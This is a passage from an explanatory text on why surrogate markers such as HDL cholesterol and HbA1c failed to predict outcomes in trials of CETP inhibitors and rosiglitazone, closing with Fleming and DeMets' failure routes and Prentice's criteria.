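If blocking CETP is dangerous, the later drugs should have harmed patients too. They should have helped if high HDL is protective, with the most benefit from the drugs that raised it most. The table gives results for dalcetrapib (Schwartz and colleagues, 2012), evacetrapib (Lincoff and colleagues, 2017) and anacetrapib (HPS3/TIMI55–REVEAL Collaborative Group, 2017). For obicetrapib, *Impact of Obicetrapib on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nicholls, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) pooled two one-year trials.

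| Drug | Patients | HDL | LDL | Ratio for main cardiovascular outcome (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +72% | −25% | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44) |
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +31 to 40% | little change | 1.04 (0.93 to 1.16) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +133% | −31% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | −18% (all non-HDL cholesterol) | 0.91 (0.85 to 0.97) |
| Obicetrapib | 2,884 | +140% | −38% | 0.77 (0.54 to 1.11) |

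The changes are from baseline, except for anacetrapib, where they are relative to placebo. The trials also defined their outcomes somewhat differently.

None of the later drugs repeated torcetrapib's result. The anacetrapib trial is the most informative, because it was twice the size of ILLUMINATE and followed patients for about four years. It found no significant excess of deaths or cancers. Blocking CETP is therefore very unlikely to have caused the excess deaths in ILLUMINATE, and the best remaining explanation is an off-target effect of torcetrapib. *Beyond Body Weight*, a 2026 review of drug development, goes further and traces the deaths to changes in aldosterone, blood pressure and electrolytes. Those changes could plausibly explain the heart attacks, but nobody has shown how they would cause deaths from infection. There were only nine such deaths, so chance may have played a part.

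The same trials also suggest that raising HDL does not prevent cardiovascular events. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL, but patients taking it had as many events as those on placebo. Dalcetrapib came closest to testing HDL alone, because it raised HDL and barely changed LDL, and it did not reduce events either. *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction* describes two large trials in which adding niacin, an older vitamin-based drug, to statins raised HDL without improving outcomes.

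Anacetrapib reduced events by 9 percent, although *Hyperalphalipoproteinemia and Beyond* lists it among the drugs that failed to do so. It doubled HDL cholesterol, but it also lowered non-HDL cholesterol, which is mostly LDL, by 17 mg/dL (0.44 mmol/L). In statin trials, a reduction of that size goes with about 10 percent fewer events, so the fall in non-HDL cholesterol can explain the whole benefit. Merck did not apply for approval.

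### Asking the genes

Geneticists had meanwhile found a way to test HDL's effect on disease without a drug. Parents pass on gene variants more or less at random, so people who inherit a variant that raises HDL resemble the treatment arm of a lifelong trial. This method, called Mendelian randomisation, works only if the variant affects disease through HDL alone. Variants in the CETP gene are unsuitable because they also lower LDL.

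Voight and colleagues (2012) used a variant in a different gene, which encodes the enzyme endothelial lipase. Carriers had HDL about 5.5 mg/dL higher than other people, with no difference in LDL. Given the usual association between HDL and heart disease, they should have had 13 percent fewer heart attacks. In data on about 21,000 people who had had a heart attack and 95,000 who hadn't, carriers had about the same odds of a heart attack as other people (odds ratio 0.99, 95 percent interval 0.88 to 1.11).

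The researchers then combined 14 variants that affect HDL into a score. The ordinary association implied that a rise of one standard deviation in HDL would cut the odds of a heart attack by 38 percent. The genetic score implied a cut of 7 percent, and the confidence interval easily included zero. With a similar score for LDL, higher LDL from inherited variants roughly doubled the odds, a stronger effect than the ordinary association implied.

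Some property of HDL may still protect the heart despite these results. The number of HDL particles or how well they work might matter more than the cholesterol inside them, and Rader had already suggested in 2007 that researchers shift their attention to function. But HDL cholesterol concentration, the marker the trials used, doesn't seem to cause the protection it predicts. The early genetic evidence for CETP inhibitors now looks like evidence for lowering LDL. Nicholls and colleagues, who are developing obicetrapib, accept this interpretation.

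Genetic evidence does not guarantee that a drug will work either. Genetic studies had long identified lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle, as a cause of heart disease. In November 2026, researchers reported the first outcome trial of a drug aimed at it, pelacarsen, in 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease. Lipoprotein(a) fell by 78 percent on average (American Heart Association, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*, 2026), but cardiovascular events did not fall significantly (Campbell, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, 2026). Gene variants act from birth, while the patients started the drug when their arteries were already diseased, so the genetic studies and the trial may have measured different effects.

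### What validation did for LDL

LDL has much stronger support as a surrogate than HDL ever had. The Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration (2010) pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 patients and found 22 percent fewer major vascular events for each 1 mmol/L (39 mg/dL) reduction in LDL. Later trials found benefits from ezetimibe, which blocks cholesterol absorption in the gut, and from antibodies against the protein PCSK9, which help the liver clear LDL from the blood. Together with the genetic results, these trials give LDL about as much support as any surrogate has.

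In ILLUMINATE, LDL ended up 22.4 mg/dL (0.58 mmol/L) lower on torcetrapib than in the control arm. The statin trials suggest that this should have reduced events by about 13 percent, for a ratio of 0.87. The actual ratio was 1.25. If patients received the full benefit of lower LDL, torcetrapib's other effects must together have raised their risk by about 44 percent (1.25 / 0.87 = 1.44). The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the benefit of lowering LDL takes a few years to build up and the trial lasted only 550 days.

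So the change in LDL may have accurately predicted the part of torcetrapib's effect that came through LDL. But a regulator who looked only at LDL would have concluded that the drug worked. The statin trials had established the overall effect of taking a statin, including its side effects. However many patients they enrolled, they couldn't show what a different molecule would do to the adrenal glands.

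Evacetrapib's failure is harder to explain, because the drug had no comparable side effect. It lowered LDL by roughly 30 mg/dL relative to placebo, which should have reduced events by about 18 percent, but the trial's confidence interval ruled out any reduction larger than 9 percent. One possible explanation is that the trial was too short, since it stopped after a median of 26 months, but there is another.

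Each LDL particle carries one molecule of a protein called apolipoprotein B (apoB), so apoB measures the number of particles. Statins lower LDL cholesterol mainly by removing particles, so the two measures fall roughly together. CETP inhibitors also reduce the cholesterol inside each particle, so LDL cholesterol falls further than the particle count does. On obicetrapib, for example, LDL cholesterol fell by 37.8 percent and apoB by only 21.7 percent. Ference and colleagues (2017) studied people with gene variants that mimic taking a statin and a CETP inhibitor together, and found that their cardiovascular risk followed apoB. If the particles cause the damage, a given fall in LDL cholesterol reduces risk less on a CETP inhibitor than on a statin.

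Torcetrapib added a harm that LDL doesn't measure. With evacetrapib, a fall in LDL may not have predicted the usual fall in cardiovascular risk. That problem would be harder to find by looking for side effects, because there may not be any.

### Obicetrapib

The pooled obicetrapib result looks the best of the five in the table, but it rests on only about 120 events, and its interval runs from nearly half as many events as in the control group to slightly more. The HCPLive (2025) report on the same analysis gives a hazard ratio of 0.72 for each 1 mmol/L of LDL lowering, with an interval of 0.45 to 1.14, which is compatible with both the statin figure of 0.78 and no benefit.

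Nicholls and colleagues emphasise that the benefit appeared after six months, with the ratio falling from 1.03 in the first half-year to 0.60 afterwards. A delay would be expected from lowering LDL, but they chose the six-month cutoff after the fact, and Nicholls's co-authors include the manufacturer's chief executive and chief scientific officer.

A much larger trial, PREVAIL, with roughly 10,000 patients, should settle the matter. While it was running, NewAmsterdam Pharma changed the main outcome to count all procedures to reopen arteries instead of only urgent ones, according to MarketBeat's *NewAmsterdam Pharma Maps Obicetrapib Strategy as PREVAIL Interim Nears*. Counting more events increases the trial's statistical power, but the added events depend more on doctors' decisions than heart attacks do. NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026) expects the result of an interim analysis in the first quarter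 of 2027.

The European Commission approved obicetrapib in September 2026 without waiting for PREVAIL's final results, and the UK regulator followed in November. The European Medicines Agency's *Summary of opinion (initial authorisation)* (2026) lists lower LDL cholesterol as the drug's benefit and high blood pressure among its most common side effects. An earlier trial in people with inherited high cholesterol found no difference in blood pressure between obicetrapib and placebo, according to Healio's *Obicetrapib tied to sizable LDL lowering on top of other therapies* (2024), so any rise may be small. The Commission requires the company to submit PREVAIL's final results, according to secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. The company's partner plans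 to start selling the drug in Germany before the end of 2026.

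## Lowering blood sugar: rosiglitazone and the disputed evidence of harm

Rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, lowers blood sugar, and American and European regulators approved it on that basis. In 2007, eight years after the American approval, two researchers combined the results of its trials and reported that it raised the risk of heart attacks. Nobody completed a trial of rosiglitazone that could settle the dispute, as CAST had done for its drugs by recording enough deaths in a single trial. The size of rosiglitazone's effect on heart attacks is still uncertain.

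### What HbA1c predicts

Glucose in the blood sticks to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. HbA1c, or glycated haemoglobin, is the percentage of haemoglobin with glucose attached. Red cells live for about four months, so HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months, and a single meal barely changes it. Doctors can diagnose diabetes at 6.5 percent or above, and often aim for about 7 percent when treating it.

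High blood sugar damages small blood vessels in the eyes, kidneys and nerves, which can lead to blindness and kidney failure. People with diabetes also have more heart attacks and strokes, which involve large vessels. HbA1c predicts both kinds of complication. In the UK Prospective Diabetes Study (UKPDS), Stratton and colleagues (2000) found that patients whose HbA1c was one percentage point lower had 37 percent fewer small-vessel complications and 14 percent fewer heart attacks.

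The same study also randomly assigned patients to intensive or conventional treatment. Over ten years, HbA1c averaged 7.0 percent with intensive treatment and 7.9 percent with conventional treatment. Intensive treatment reduced small-vessel complications by 25 percent. Heart attacks fell by 16 percent, just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052).

HbA1c therefore had good support as a surrogate for damage to the eyes and kidneys, but much weaker support for heart attacks. Yet more than 65 percent of deaths among people with diabetes have cardiovascular causes (Nissen and Wolski, 2007, *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction and Death*). The early trials of rosiglitazone were too small to show its effect on either kind of complication.

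### The 2007 meta-analysis

Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski, of the Cleveland Clinic, collected trial summaries from FDA documents, journals and a website where GlaxoSmithKline posted trial results. They did not have individual patients' records. They found 42 trials that met their criteria and had at least one heart attack or cardiovascular death. In each trial, patients had taken rosiglitazone for more than 24 weeks, and a randomised control group had taken a placebo or other diabetes drugs.

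In the trials, there were 86 heart attacks among 15,560 patients on rosiglitazone and 72 among 12,283 controls. Nissen and Wolski calculated an odds ratio of 1.43 (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.98). The odds of an event are the number of patients who have it divided by the number who don't. When events are this rare, the odds ratio is nearly the same as the ratio of the two risks. The odds ratio was 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) for cardiovascular death, with 39 cases against 22, and 1.18 (0.89 to 1.55) for death from any cause.

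Dividing these counts gives a slightly lower heart attack rate on rosiglitazone, 0.55 percent against 0.59 percent. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, trace this reversal to the unequal sizes of the treatment arms. One of the longest trials, ADOPT, had about two control patients for each patient on rosiglitazone. In the 40 smaller trials, most of them short, patients on rosiglitazone outnumbered controls by 11,469 to 6,754. Patients in a long trial have more time to have a heart attack, so pooling all the patients makes the control group look worse. Nissen and Wolski avoided this error by comparing patients within each trial before combining the results.

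Other objections were harder to answer. Investigators in most of the trials had not been looking for heart attacks, and no independent committee had checked the diagnoses. Nissen and Wolski acknowledged that reclassifying a few events could change the odds ratios. *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events* describes a later FDA data set of 54 rosiglitazone trials. In 66 percent of them, control patients dropped out at a higher rate than rosiglitazone patients. If researchers stopped recording events when patients left, they had more time to record heart attacks among rosiglitazone patients, which would exaggerate the harm.

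Researchers also disagreed about how to handle trials in which nobody had a heart attack. Nissen and Wolski left these trials out because calculating their odds ratios would require dividing by zero. George Diamond and colleagues criticized the analysis and obtained lower odds ratios with other methods, according to HealthDay's *Researchers Fault Recent Meta-Analysis on Rosiglitazone*. But a trial without events provides no information about whether the drug multiplies the risk by 1.4 or leaves it unchanged, though it does suggest that the absolute risk is small.

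In *Rosiglitazone*, Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari (2009) tested how much these choices mattered. Of the 54 eligible trials they found, 16 had no heart attacks and 31 had no cardiovascular deaths. When they included all 54 and compared absolute risks, the increases in heart attacks (*p* = 0.06) and cardiovascular deaths (*p* = 0.16) were not significant. When they kept only comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the sole difference between the arms, the odds ratios for both outcomes rose and became significant. In one version of this stricter comparison, the drug caused an additional heart attack in about one patient in 476, with an interval from one in 244 to one in 10,000.

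Almost all of their estimates suggested harm, so the meta-analysis was a good reason to run a proper trial. It was weak evidence for any particular size of effect, and even weaker evidence of an effect on deaths. In July 2007, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence indicated an increased risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review named after rosiglitazone's drug class.

### The RECORD trial

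The European regulator had asked for a trial of cardiovascular outcomes in 2000, and that trial, RECORD, was already under way. RECORD enrolled 4,447 patients whose blood sugar was too high on one of two older drugs, metformin or a sulfonylurea. The investigators randomly assigned 2,220 to add rosiglitazone and 2,227 to take the two older drugs together.

*Rosiglitazone evaluated for cardiovascular outcomes in oral agent combination therapy* (Home, Pocock and colleagues, 2009) reports the results after an average of 5.5 years. In the rosiglitazone arm, 321 patients had died of cardiovascular causes or been hospitalized with cardiovascular disease, against 323 controls, for a hazard ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). This ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent, which was the trial's aim. The hazard ratio for heart attacks was 1.14, but its interval of 0.80 to 1.63 included both no effect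 and the 43 percent increase from the meta-analysis. HbA1c was lower on rosiglitazone after five years.

RECORD was open-label, like the first phase of CAST. This matters more for hospital admissions than for deaths, because a doctor decides whether to admit a patient and what to report. Doctors who know the treatment can also change the rest of a patient's care. By the fifth year, 55 percent of patients on rosiglitazone were taking a statin, compared with 46 percent of controls, according to RxFiles' *Diabetes RECORD Trial Summary*. The extra statins could have hidden some of the harm.

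FDA advisers also worried that the investigators had missed events. The agency ordered GlaxoSmithKline to commission a review from the Duke Clinical Research Institute. Doctors there searched the trial's records for possible deaths, heart attacks and strokes, and judged each one without knowing which drug the patient had taken. Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues (2013), in *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial*, found 139 deaths on rosiglitazone and 160 in the control arm. The hazard ratio for death was 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08), the same as in the original analysis, and the ratio for heart attacks fell only from 1.14 to 1.13.

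The review made it much less likely that biased classification had produced RECORD's result. It could not correct for the difference in statin use or find heart attacks that were never recorded. The reviewers also had enough information to judge the cause of only 45.5 percent of the deaths. The trial's most reassuring evidence is the figure for deaths from all causes, which doesn't depend on those judgements.

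### What regulators did

American and European regulators had to act before the Duke review was finished, and on 23 September 2010 they reached different decisions. The European Medicines Agency (2010) concluded that rosiglitazone's risks outweighed its benefits and recommended suspending it. The FDA kept it on the market under severe restrictions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA to limit access to diabetes drug Avandia* (2010), existing patients had to sign a statement that they understood the risks. New patients could get the drug only if other treatments had failed to control their blood sugar and they had a medical reason not to take pioglitazone (Actos), the other drug in its class on the market.

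NEJM's *FDA and EMA Split on Fate of Avandia* (2010) reports that the FDA also halted TIDE, a trial that would have compared rosiglitazone with pioglitazone and with a placebo. Halting the trial protected patients from a drug that might be dangerous when an alternative was available, but it also ended the best chance of finding out whether rosiglitazone was dangerous.

After the review of RECORD, the FDA lifted the main restrictions in November 2013. Janet Woodcock, the head of its drug centre, said the agency's "level of concern is considerably reduced" (American College of Cardiology, *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia*, 2013). The FDA (2015) ended the remaining safety programme, saying that the data did not demonstrate more heart attacks on rosiglitazone than on metformin and sulfonylureas. European regulators did not bring the drug back.

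### The patient-level data

GlaxoSmithKline later let outside researchers use the records of individual patients. Wallach, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, obtained these records for 33 trials other than RECORD, with 21,156 patients. They compared the records from 29 of these trials with the company summaries that earlier meta-analyses had used, and in 26 trials the records contained more heart attacks than the summaries. The earlier dispute had therefore relied on a small number of events that were incompletely counted.

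The main analysis combined heart attacks, heart failure and deaths, and gave an odds ratio of 1.33 (1.09 to 1.61). Heart failure accounted for much of the increase. The table lists the estimates for separate outcomes alongside those from the earlier studies. All are odds ratios except the figures from RECORD, which are hazard ratios.

| Evidence | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death | Heart failure |
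|---|---|---|---|
| Nissen and Wolski, 42 trials | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) | 1.64 (0.98 to 2.74) | not analysed |
| RECORD, original analysis | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) | 2.10 (1.35 to 3.27) |
| RECORD, Duke review | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) | not analysed |
| Wallach and colleagues, patient records | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.15 (0.55 to 2.41) | 1.54 (1.14 to 2.09) |
| Wallach and colleagues, with summaries of other trials | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) | 1.12 (0.72 to 1.74) | not analysed |

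The estimated ratios for heart attack are all above 1, but later analyses of more data gave smaller ones. Across all the methods Wallach and colleagues tried, the ratio ranged from 1.07 to 1.30, and most of the intervals included 1. The best reading is probably that rosiglitazone modestly increases heart attacks, but the data are also consistent with no increase.

No study has established rosiglitazone's effect on mortality as CAST did for encainide and flecainide. The confidence intervals for cardiovascular death are wide, and in RECORD fewer patients died on rosiglitazone than in the comparison group. According to the 2021 correction to *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data*, the paper's counts of fatal events differed from those in other reports for four trials, by as many as 28 in one of them. Graham and colleagues (2010) found 14 percent more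 deaths among elderly Medicare patients on rosiglitazone than among those on pioglitazone. But doctors had chosen each patient's drug, and a comparison with pioglitazone can't show whether rosiglitazone is worse than no drug.

The evidence that rosiglitazone causes heart failure is much stronger. In RECORD, 61 patients on the drug died of heart failure or were hospitalised with it, against 29 controls. The patient records also linked the drug to heart failure. There is a plausible mechanism too, since rosiglitazone makes the body retain fluid, which gives the heart more blood to pump. By the fifth year of RECORD, 13 percent of patients on the drug were taking strong diuretics, which remove fluid, against 8 percent of controls. European regulators had known of the risk since they authorised the drug in 2000, and barred patients with heart failure from taking it.

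It is less clear how rosiglitazone would cause heart attacks. Nissen and Wolski noted that it raised LDL cholesterol by 18.6 percent at the higher dose, though they thought the apparent harm had come too quickly for LDL to be the whole explanation. Pioglitazone acts on the same receptor and also lowers blood sugar, but in the placebo-controlled PROactive trial it reduced a combined count of heart attacks, strokes and deaths (hazard ratio 0.84, *p* = 0.027). That was a secondary outcome, and the primary result was not significant. Still, a doctor who knew only how much each drug lowered HbA1c would have had no reason to expect either to be safer for the heart.

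### ACCORD: a lower target and more deaths

While the rosiglitazone trials tested one drug, the ACCORD trial tested whether patients do better when doctors use whatever drugs are needed to bring HbA1c close to normal. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the trial, which enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes who had cardiovascular disease or a high risk of it. Their average age was 62, and their average HbA1c was about 8 percent. The investigators randomly assigned 5,128 to a target below 6 percent and 5,123 to a target of 7.0 to 7.9 percent.

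The intensive strategy lowered HbA1c as planned, to a median of 6.4 percent after a year, compared with 7.5 percent in the standard arm. The institute ended the intensive treatment in February 2008, after an average of three and a half years, because more of those patients were dying. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (ACCORD, 2008) reports 257 deaths in the intensive arm and 203 in the standard arm, a hazard ratio of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46), or about one additional death for every 95 patients. Non-fatal heart attacks were 24 percent lower in the intensive arm, so even a trial that counted them instead of deaths would have favoured the harmful strategy.

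The lower end of ACCORD's confidence interval for death is barely above 1, and other trials did not find the same increase in deaths. Turnbull and colleagues (2009) pooled ACCORD with UKPDS and two other trials of intensive treatment, about 27,000 patients in all. Intensive treatment reduced heart attacks by 15 percent, and the hazard ratio for death was 1.04 (0.90 to 1.20). ACCORD is therefore good evidence against using its strategy in patients like those it enrolled, but it doesn't show that lowering HbA1c generally raises the risk of death.

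The investigators could not identify the cause. Intensive treatment led to more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar and more weight gain, and patients took more drugs at once. About 91 percent of them took rosiglitazone at some point, compared with 58 percent in the standard arm, but the investigators did not find that this explained the deaths. Riddle and colleagues (2010) found that the excess risk occurred among intensively treated patients whose HbA1c stayed above 7 percent. Patients whose blood sugar responds easily may be healthier to begin with, like the healthy responders in CAST, so this finding does not establish that low HbA1c is safe or that the danger lies in failing to reach it.

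### The demand for outcome trials

In December 2008, the FDA told companies to show that new diabetes drugs did not cause serious cardiovascular harm. Companies could still use HbA1c to show that a drug worked, but they also had to compare major cardiovascular events, usually cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes, between the drug and a control. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the company might have to run another trial after approval.

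The cost of this rule depends on the number of events. With two equal arms, the standard error of the logarithm of a hazard ratio is about 2 divided by the square root of the total number of events, *d*. For a drug that truly makes no difference, an 80 percent chance of getting the upper limit below a threshold *T* requires:

*d* = 4 × 2.802² / (ln *T*)²

This gives 91 events for a threshold of 1.8 and 456 for a threshold of 1.3. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, observing 456 events requires 22,800 patient-years, for instance 5,700 patients followed for four years. That compares with 126 patients in the earlier example of a marker trial.

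Four of the resulting trials, with about 47,500 patients in total, show the range of outcomes. *Saxagliptin and cardiovascular outcomes in patients with type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2013) reports the first. Green and colleagues (2015) tested sitagliptin, a drug of the same type as saxagliptin. Zinman and colleagues (2015) tested empagliflozin, and Marso and colleagues (2016) tested liraglutide. All four trials compared the drug with a placebo.

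| Drug | Patients | HbA1c, points below placebo | Major cardiovascular events | Hospital admission for heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 16,492 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 1.00 (0.89 to 1.12) | 1.27 (1.07 to 1.51) |
| Sitagliptin | 14,671 | 0.3 | 0.98 (0.89 to 1.08) | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) |
| Empagliflozin | 7,020 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.86 (0.74 to 0.99) | 0.65 (0.50 to 0.85) |
| Liraglutide | 9,340 | 0.4 | 0.87 (0.78 to 0.97) | 0.87 (0.73 to 1.05) |

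The last two columns give hazard ratios. For sitagliptin, major events also include hospital admissions for unstable angina. The differences in HbA1c are small partly by design, since doctors could add other diabetes drugs in either arm. These trials therefore measured the drugs' other effects and provide little evidence about the effect of lowering HbA1c itself.

Empagliflozin unexpectedly reduced cardiovascular deaths by 38 percent and deaths from any cause by 32 percent in a trial that was required to rule out harm. It is an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that makes the kidneys pass glucose and sodium into the urine. Companies then ran trials aimed at heart failure, as AJMC's *Deeper Dive Into Rosiglitazone Data Reveals Link to CV Risk* recounts. In one, DAPA-HF, McMurray and colleagues (2019) gave dapagliflozin, another SGLT2 inhibitor, or a placebo to 4,744 patients with heart failure,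 more than half of whom did not have diabetes. Dapagliflozin reduced worsening heart failure and cardiovascular death by 26 percent, and the reduction was similar in patients with and without diabetes. Lower blood sugar can hardly explain the benefit in people whose blood sugar was not high. A regulator who judged these drugs by HbA1c alone would have approved them without learning about their benefits for the heart, which are the best reason to prescribe them.

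The rule could miss heart failure, which is not usually counted among major cardiovascular events. Saxagliptin easily met the 1.3 threshold even though it increased hospitalizations for heart failure. Rosiglitazone might also have passed, because its hazard ratio for cardiovascular death, heart attack or stroke in RECORD was 0.93, with an upper confidence limit of 1.15.

By 2018, none of the large trials had found an increase in major cardiovascular events, and companies complained about the expense. FDA advisers voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement. In March 2020, the agency withdrew the 2008 guidance and proposed a replacement without the two thresholds. In the draft, it asked for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to a new drug before approval, including exposure in older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. If the control group were equally large and 1 percent of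 patients had a major event each year, there would be about 80 events across both groups. With that many events, researchers could reliably detect a reduction of nearly half, but not one as small as the 14 percent reduction with empagliflozin.

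## Why a marker that predicts an outcome can fail as a substitute for it

Extra heartbeats, HDL cholesterol and HbA1c all help doctors predict which patients will have a heart attack or die. Encainide reduced extra heartbeats, torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol and rosiglitazone lowered HbA1c, but none of the three drugs protected the heart as expected. Fleming and DeMets (1996) explain in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* that a marker's correlation with an outcome is not enough to make it a valid substitute for that outcome.

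A correlate tracks the outcome from patient to patient, but a surrogate must also predict how treatment will change that outcome. For example, HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and patients with fewer of them are closer to AIDS and death. Fleming reviewed 16 major trials of early HIV drugs. Treatment delayed AIDS or death in eight of them, and CD4 counts improved significantly in seven of those eight. But CD4 counts also improved in six of the eight trials in which treatment did not delay AIDS or death. Knowing that CD4 counts had improved therefore barely helped to predict a benefit, since treatment delayed AIDS or death in 54 percent of the trials with improved counts (7 of 13) and in half of all 16 trials.

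### Four causal routes to failure

Fleming and DeMets drew four diagrams of how a correlate can fail as a substitute for an outcome. In the simplest, the marker isn't on the causal path from the disease to the outcome. A scarred heart produces both extra beats and fatal rhythms, so the beats could predict deaths even if suppressing them didn't prevent any. HDL cholesterol is probably another such marker, since gene variants that raise it don't seem to prevent heart attacks. Fleming and DeMets worried about a similar problem in a trial of whether the drug finasteride could prevent prostate cancer, because the trial counted cancers found by biopsy. About 30 percent of men over 50 have a prostate cancer that causes no symptoms, but fewer than 3 percent of men develop a fatal one. A drug could prevent many of the harmless cancers without preventing any deaths.

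Sometimes the marker is on a causal path to the outcome, but the disease also causes the outcome through other paths. High blood sugar is only one of the ways diabetes damages the heart and arteries. Blood pressure and LDL cholesterol also contribute, and a drug that lowers only blood sugar doesn't improve either. Rosiglitazone lowered blood sugar but raised LDL cholesterol.

A drug can also affect an outcome through a pathway that the marker does not reflect. Empagliflozin lowered HbA1c only slightly but greatly reduced hospital admissions for heart failure. Judging the drug by HbA1c alone would have missed most of its benefit.

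Fleming and DeMets thought surrogates usually fail because the drug affects the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Examples include torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone, rosiglitazone's fluid retention and, probably, the slowed conduction that made encainide and flecainide dangerous. In six trials, quinidine, an older antiarrhythmic, kept 50 percent of patients in normal rhythm for a year after treatment for atrial fibrillation, compared with 25 percent of patients who didn't take it. But it also raised mortality from 0.8 to 2.9 percent.

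Even in trials that count deaths, researchers can miss such harm if they count only the deaths they expect to prevent. Fleming and DeMets cite an analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering treatments, most of which predated statins. On average, cholesterol fell by 10 percent and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9 percent, but deaths from other causes rose by 24 percent and total mortality rose by 1 percent. A later trial of simvastatin, a statin, lowered cholesterol by 25 percent and total mortality by 30 percent, so the rise in other deaths was not an unavoidable result of lowering cholesterol.

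A marker can still be useful when a drug causes off-target harm. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, an article on when treatment effects on a surrogate predict survival, distinguishes two kinds of lethal toxicity. If the toxicity is independent of the marker, drugs that improve the marker more will still tend to extend survival more. But if the toxicity grows in proportion to the benefit, a larger improvement in the marker may bring no gain in survival.

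A drug can fail by several of these routes at once, and researchers often can't separate them afterwards. In CAST, suppressing the extra beats may have done nothing while slowed conduction killed patients, or it may have saved some patients while slowed conduction killed more. The trial's results fit both accounts. Fleming and DeMets acknowledged that they could only speculate about which routes explained the failures they described.

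A surrogate is most likely to work when a disease has one causal path, the marker is on that path, and the drug acts only through the marker. Even then, the change in the marker has to be large enough and last long enough to affect the outcome. In 1996, Fleming and DeMets feared that protease inhibitors, then new HIV drugs, would lower the amount of virus in the blood too briefly to help patients. Drug combinations later kept it low for years.

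### Prentice's criteria

Statisticians had already tried to say exactly what a surrogate must do. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a test for a treatment effect on the surrogate should also be a valid test for a treatment effect on the true endpoint. Let *Z* be the treatment (drug or control), *S* the surrogate and *T* the true endpoint. P(*T* | *Z*) means the distribution of outcomes among patients who receive treatment *Z*. The definition then requires that:

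P(*S* | *Z*) = P(*S*) if and only if P(*T* | *Z*) = P(*T*)

In words, the drug changes the surrogate exactly when it changes the outcome. Statisticians usually check this through four conditions:

1. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(*S* | *Z*) ≠ P(*S*).
2. The treatment affects the outcome: P(*T* | *Z*) ≠ P(*T*).
3. The surrogate predicts the outcome: P(*T* | *S*) ≠ P(*T*).
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome: P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

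The last condition, full capture, is by far the most demanding. It requires that two patients with the same marker level face the same risk, whichever treatment they took. Bone density failed this condition in a four-year trial of sodium fluoride that Fleming and DeMets describe, in which 202 women with osteoporosis took fluoride or a placebo. Bone density in the lower spine rose by 35 percent on fluoride, but the women taking it had 163 new spinal fractures, against 136 on placebo, and 72 other fractures, against 24. The investigators concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but more brittle. A woman with dense bones from fluoride is therefore at higher risk than a woman whose bones are equally dense without it.

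Full capture has a useful consequence. If it holds, the outcome under each treatment depends only on how many patients end up at each marker level:

P(*T* | *Z*) = Σₛ P(*T* | *S* = *s*) × P(*S* = *s* | *Z*)

Any drug that changes the outcomes must also change the mix of marker levels.

A company with a promising marker result needs the opposite inference, from the marker to the outcome. *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that full capture doesn't guarantee this inference. Suppose that 30 percent of patients with a low marker die, and 20 percent of those with a medium or high one. A drug that moves patients from medium to high changes the marker but prevents no deaths, even though full capture holds. This can't happen if the marker has only two levels with different death rates, because any change in the share of patients at each level changes the number of deaths.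 Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's working criteria match his definition only when the endpoints are binary.

### Why one trial rarely settles the matter

To check that a marker fully captures a drug's effect, researchers have to show that the drug makes no difference to the outcome among patients with the same marker level. Failing to find a significant difference isn't enough, because a small trial would usually miss one even if it existed. They need a trial with many deaths, the kind of trial the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary. Fleming and DeMets observe that validation usually takes far more patients than a typical late-stage trial enrols.

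Enrolling more patients doesn't solve every problem, because random assignment makes the two arms alike at the start but doesn't make patients alike who later reach the same marker level. Two people might each have ten extra heartbeats an hour, one on flecainide and one on placebo. The person on placebo has ten without the drug. The person on flecainide might have had a hundred without it, and so may have a much more damaged heart. If patients like these die at different rates, the cause may be their hearts and not the drug, and if they die at the same rate, a difference between their hearts may be hiding an effect of the drug.

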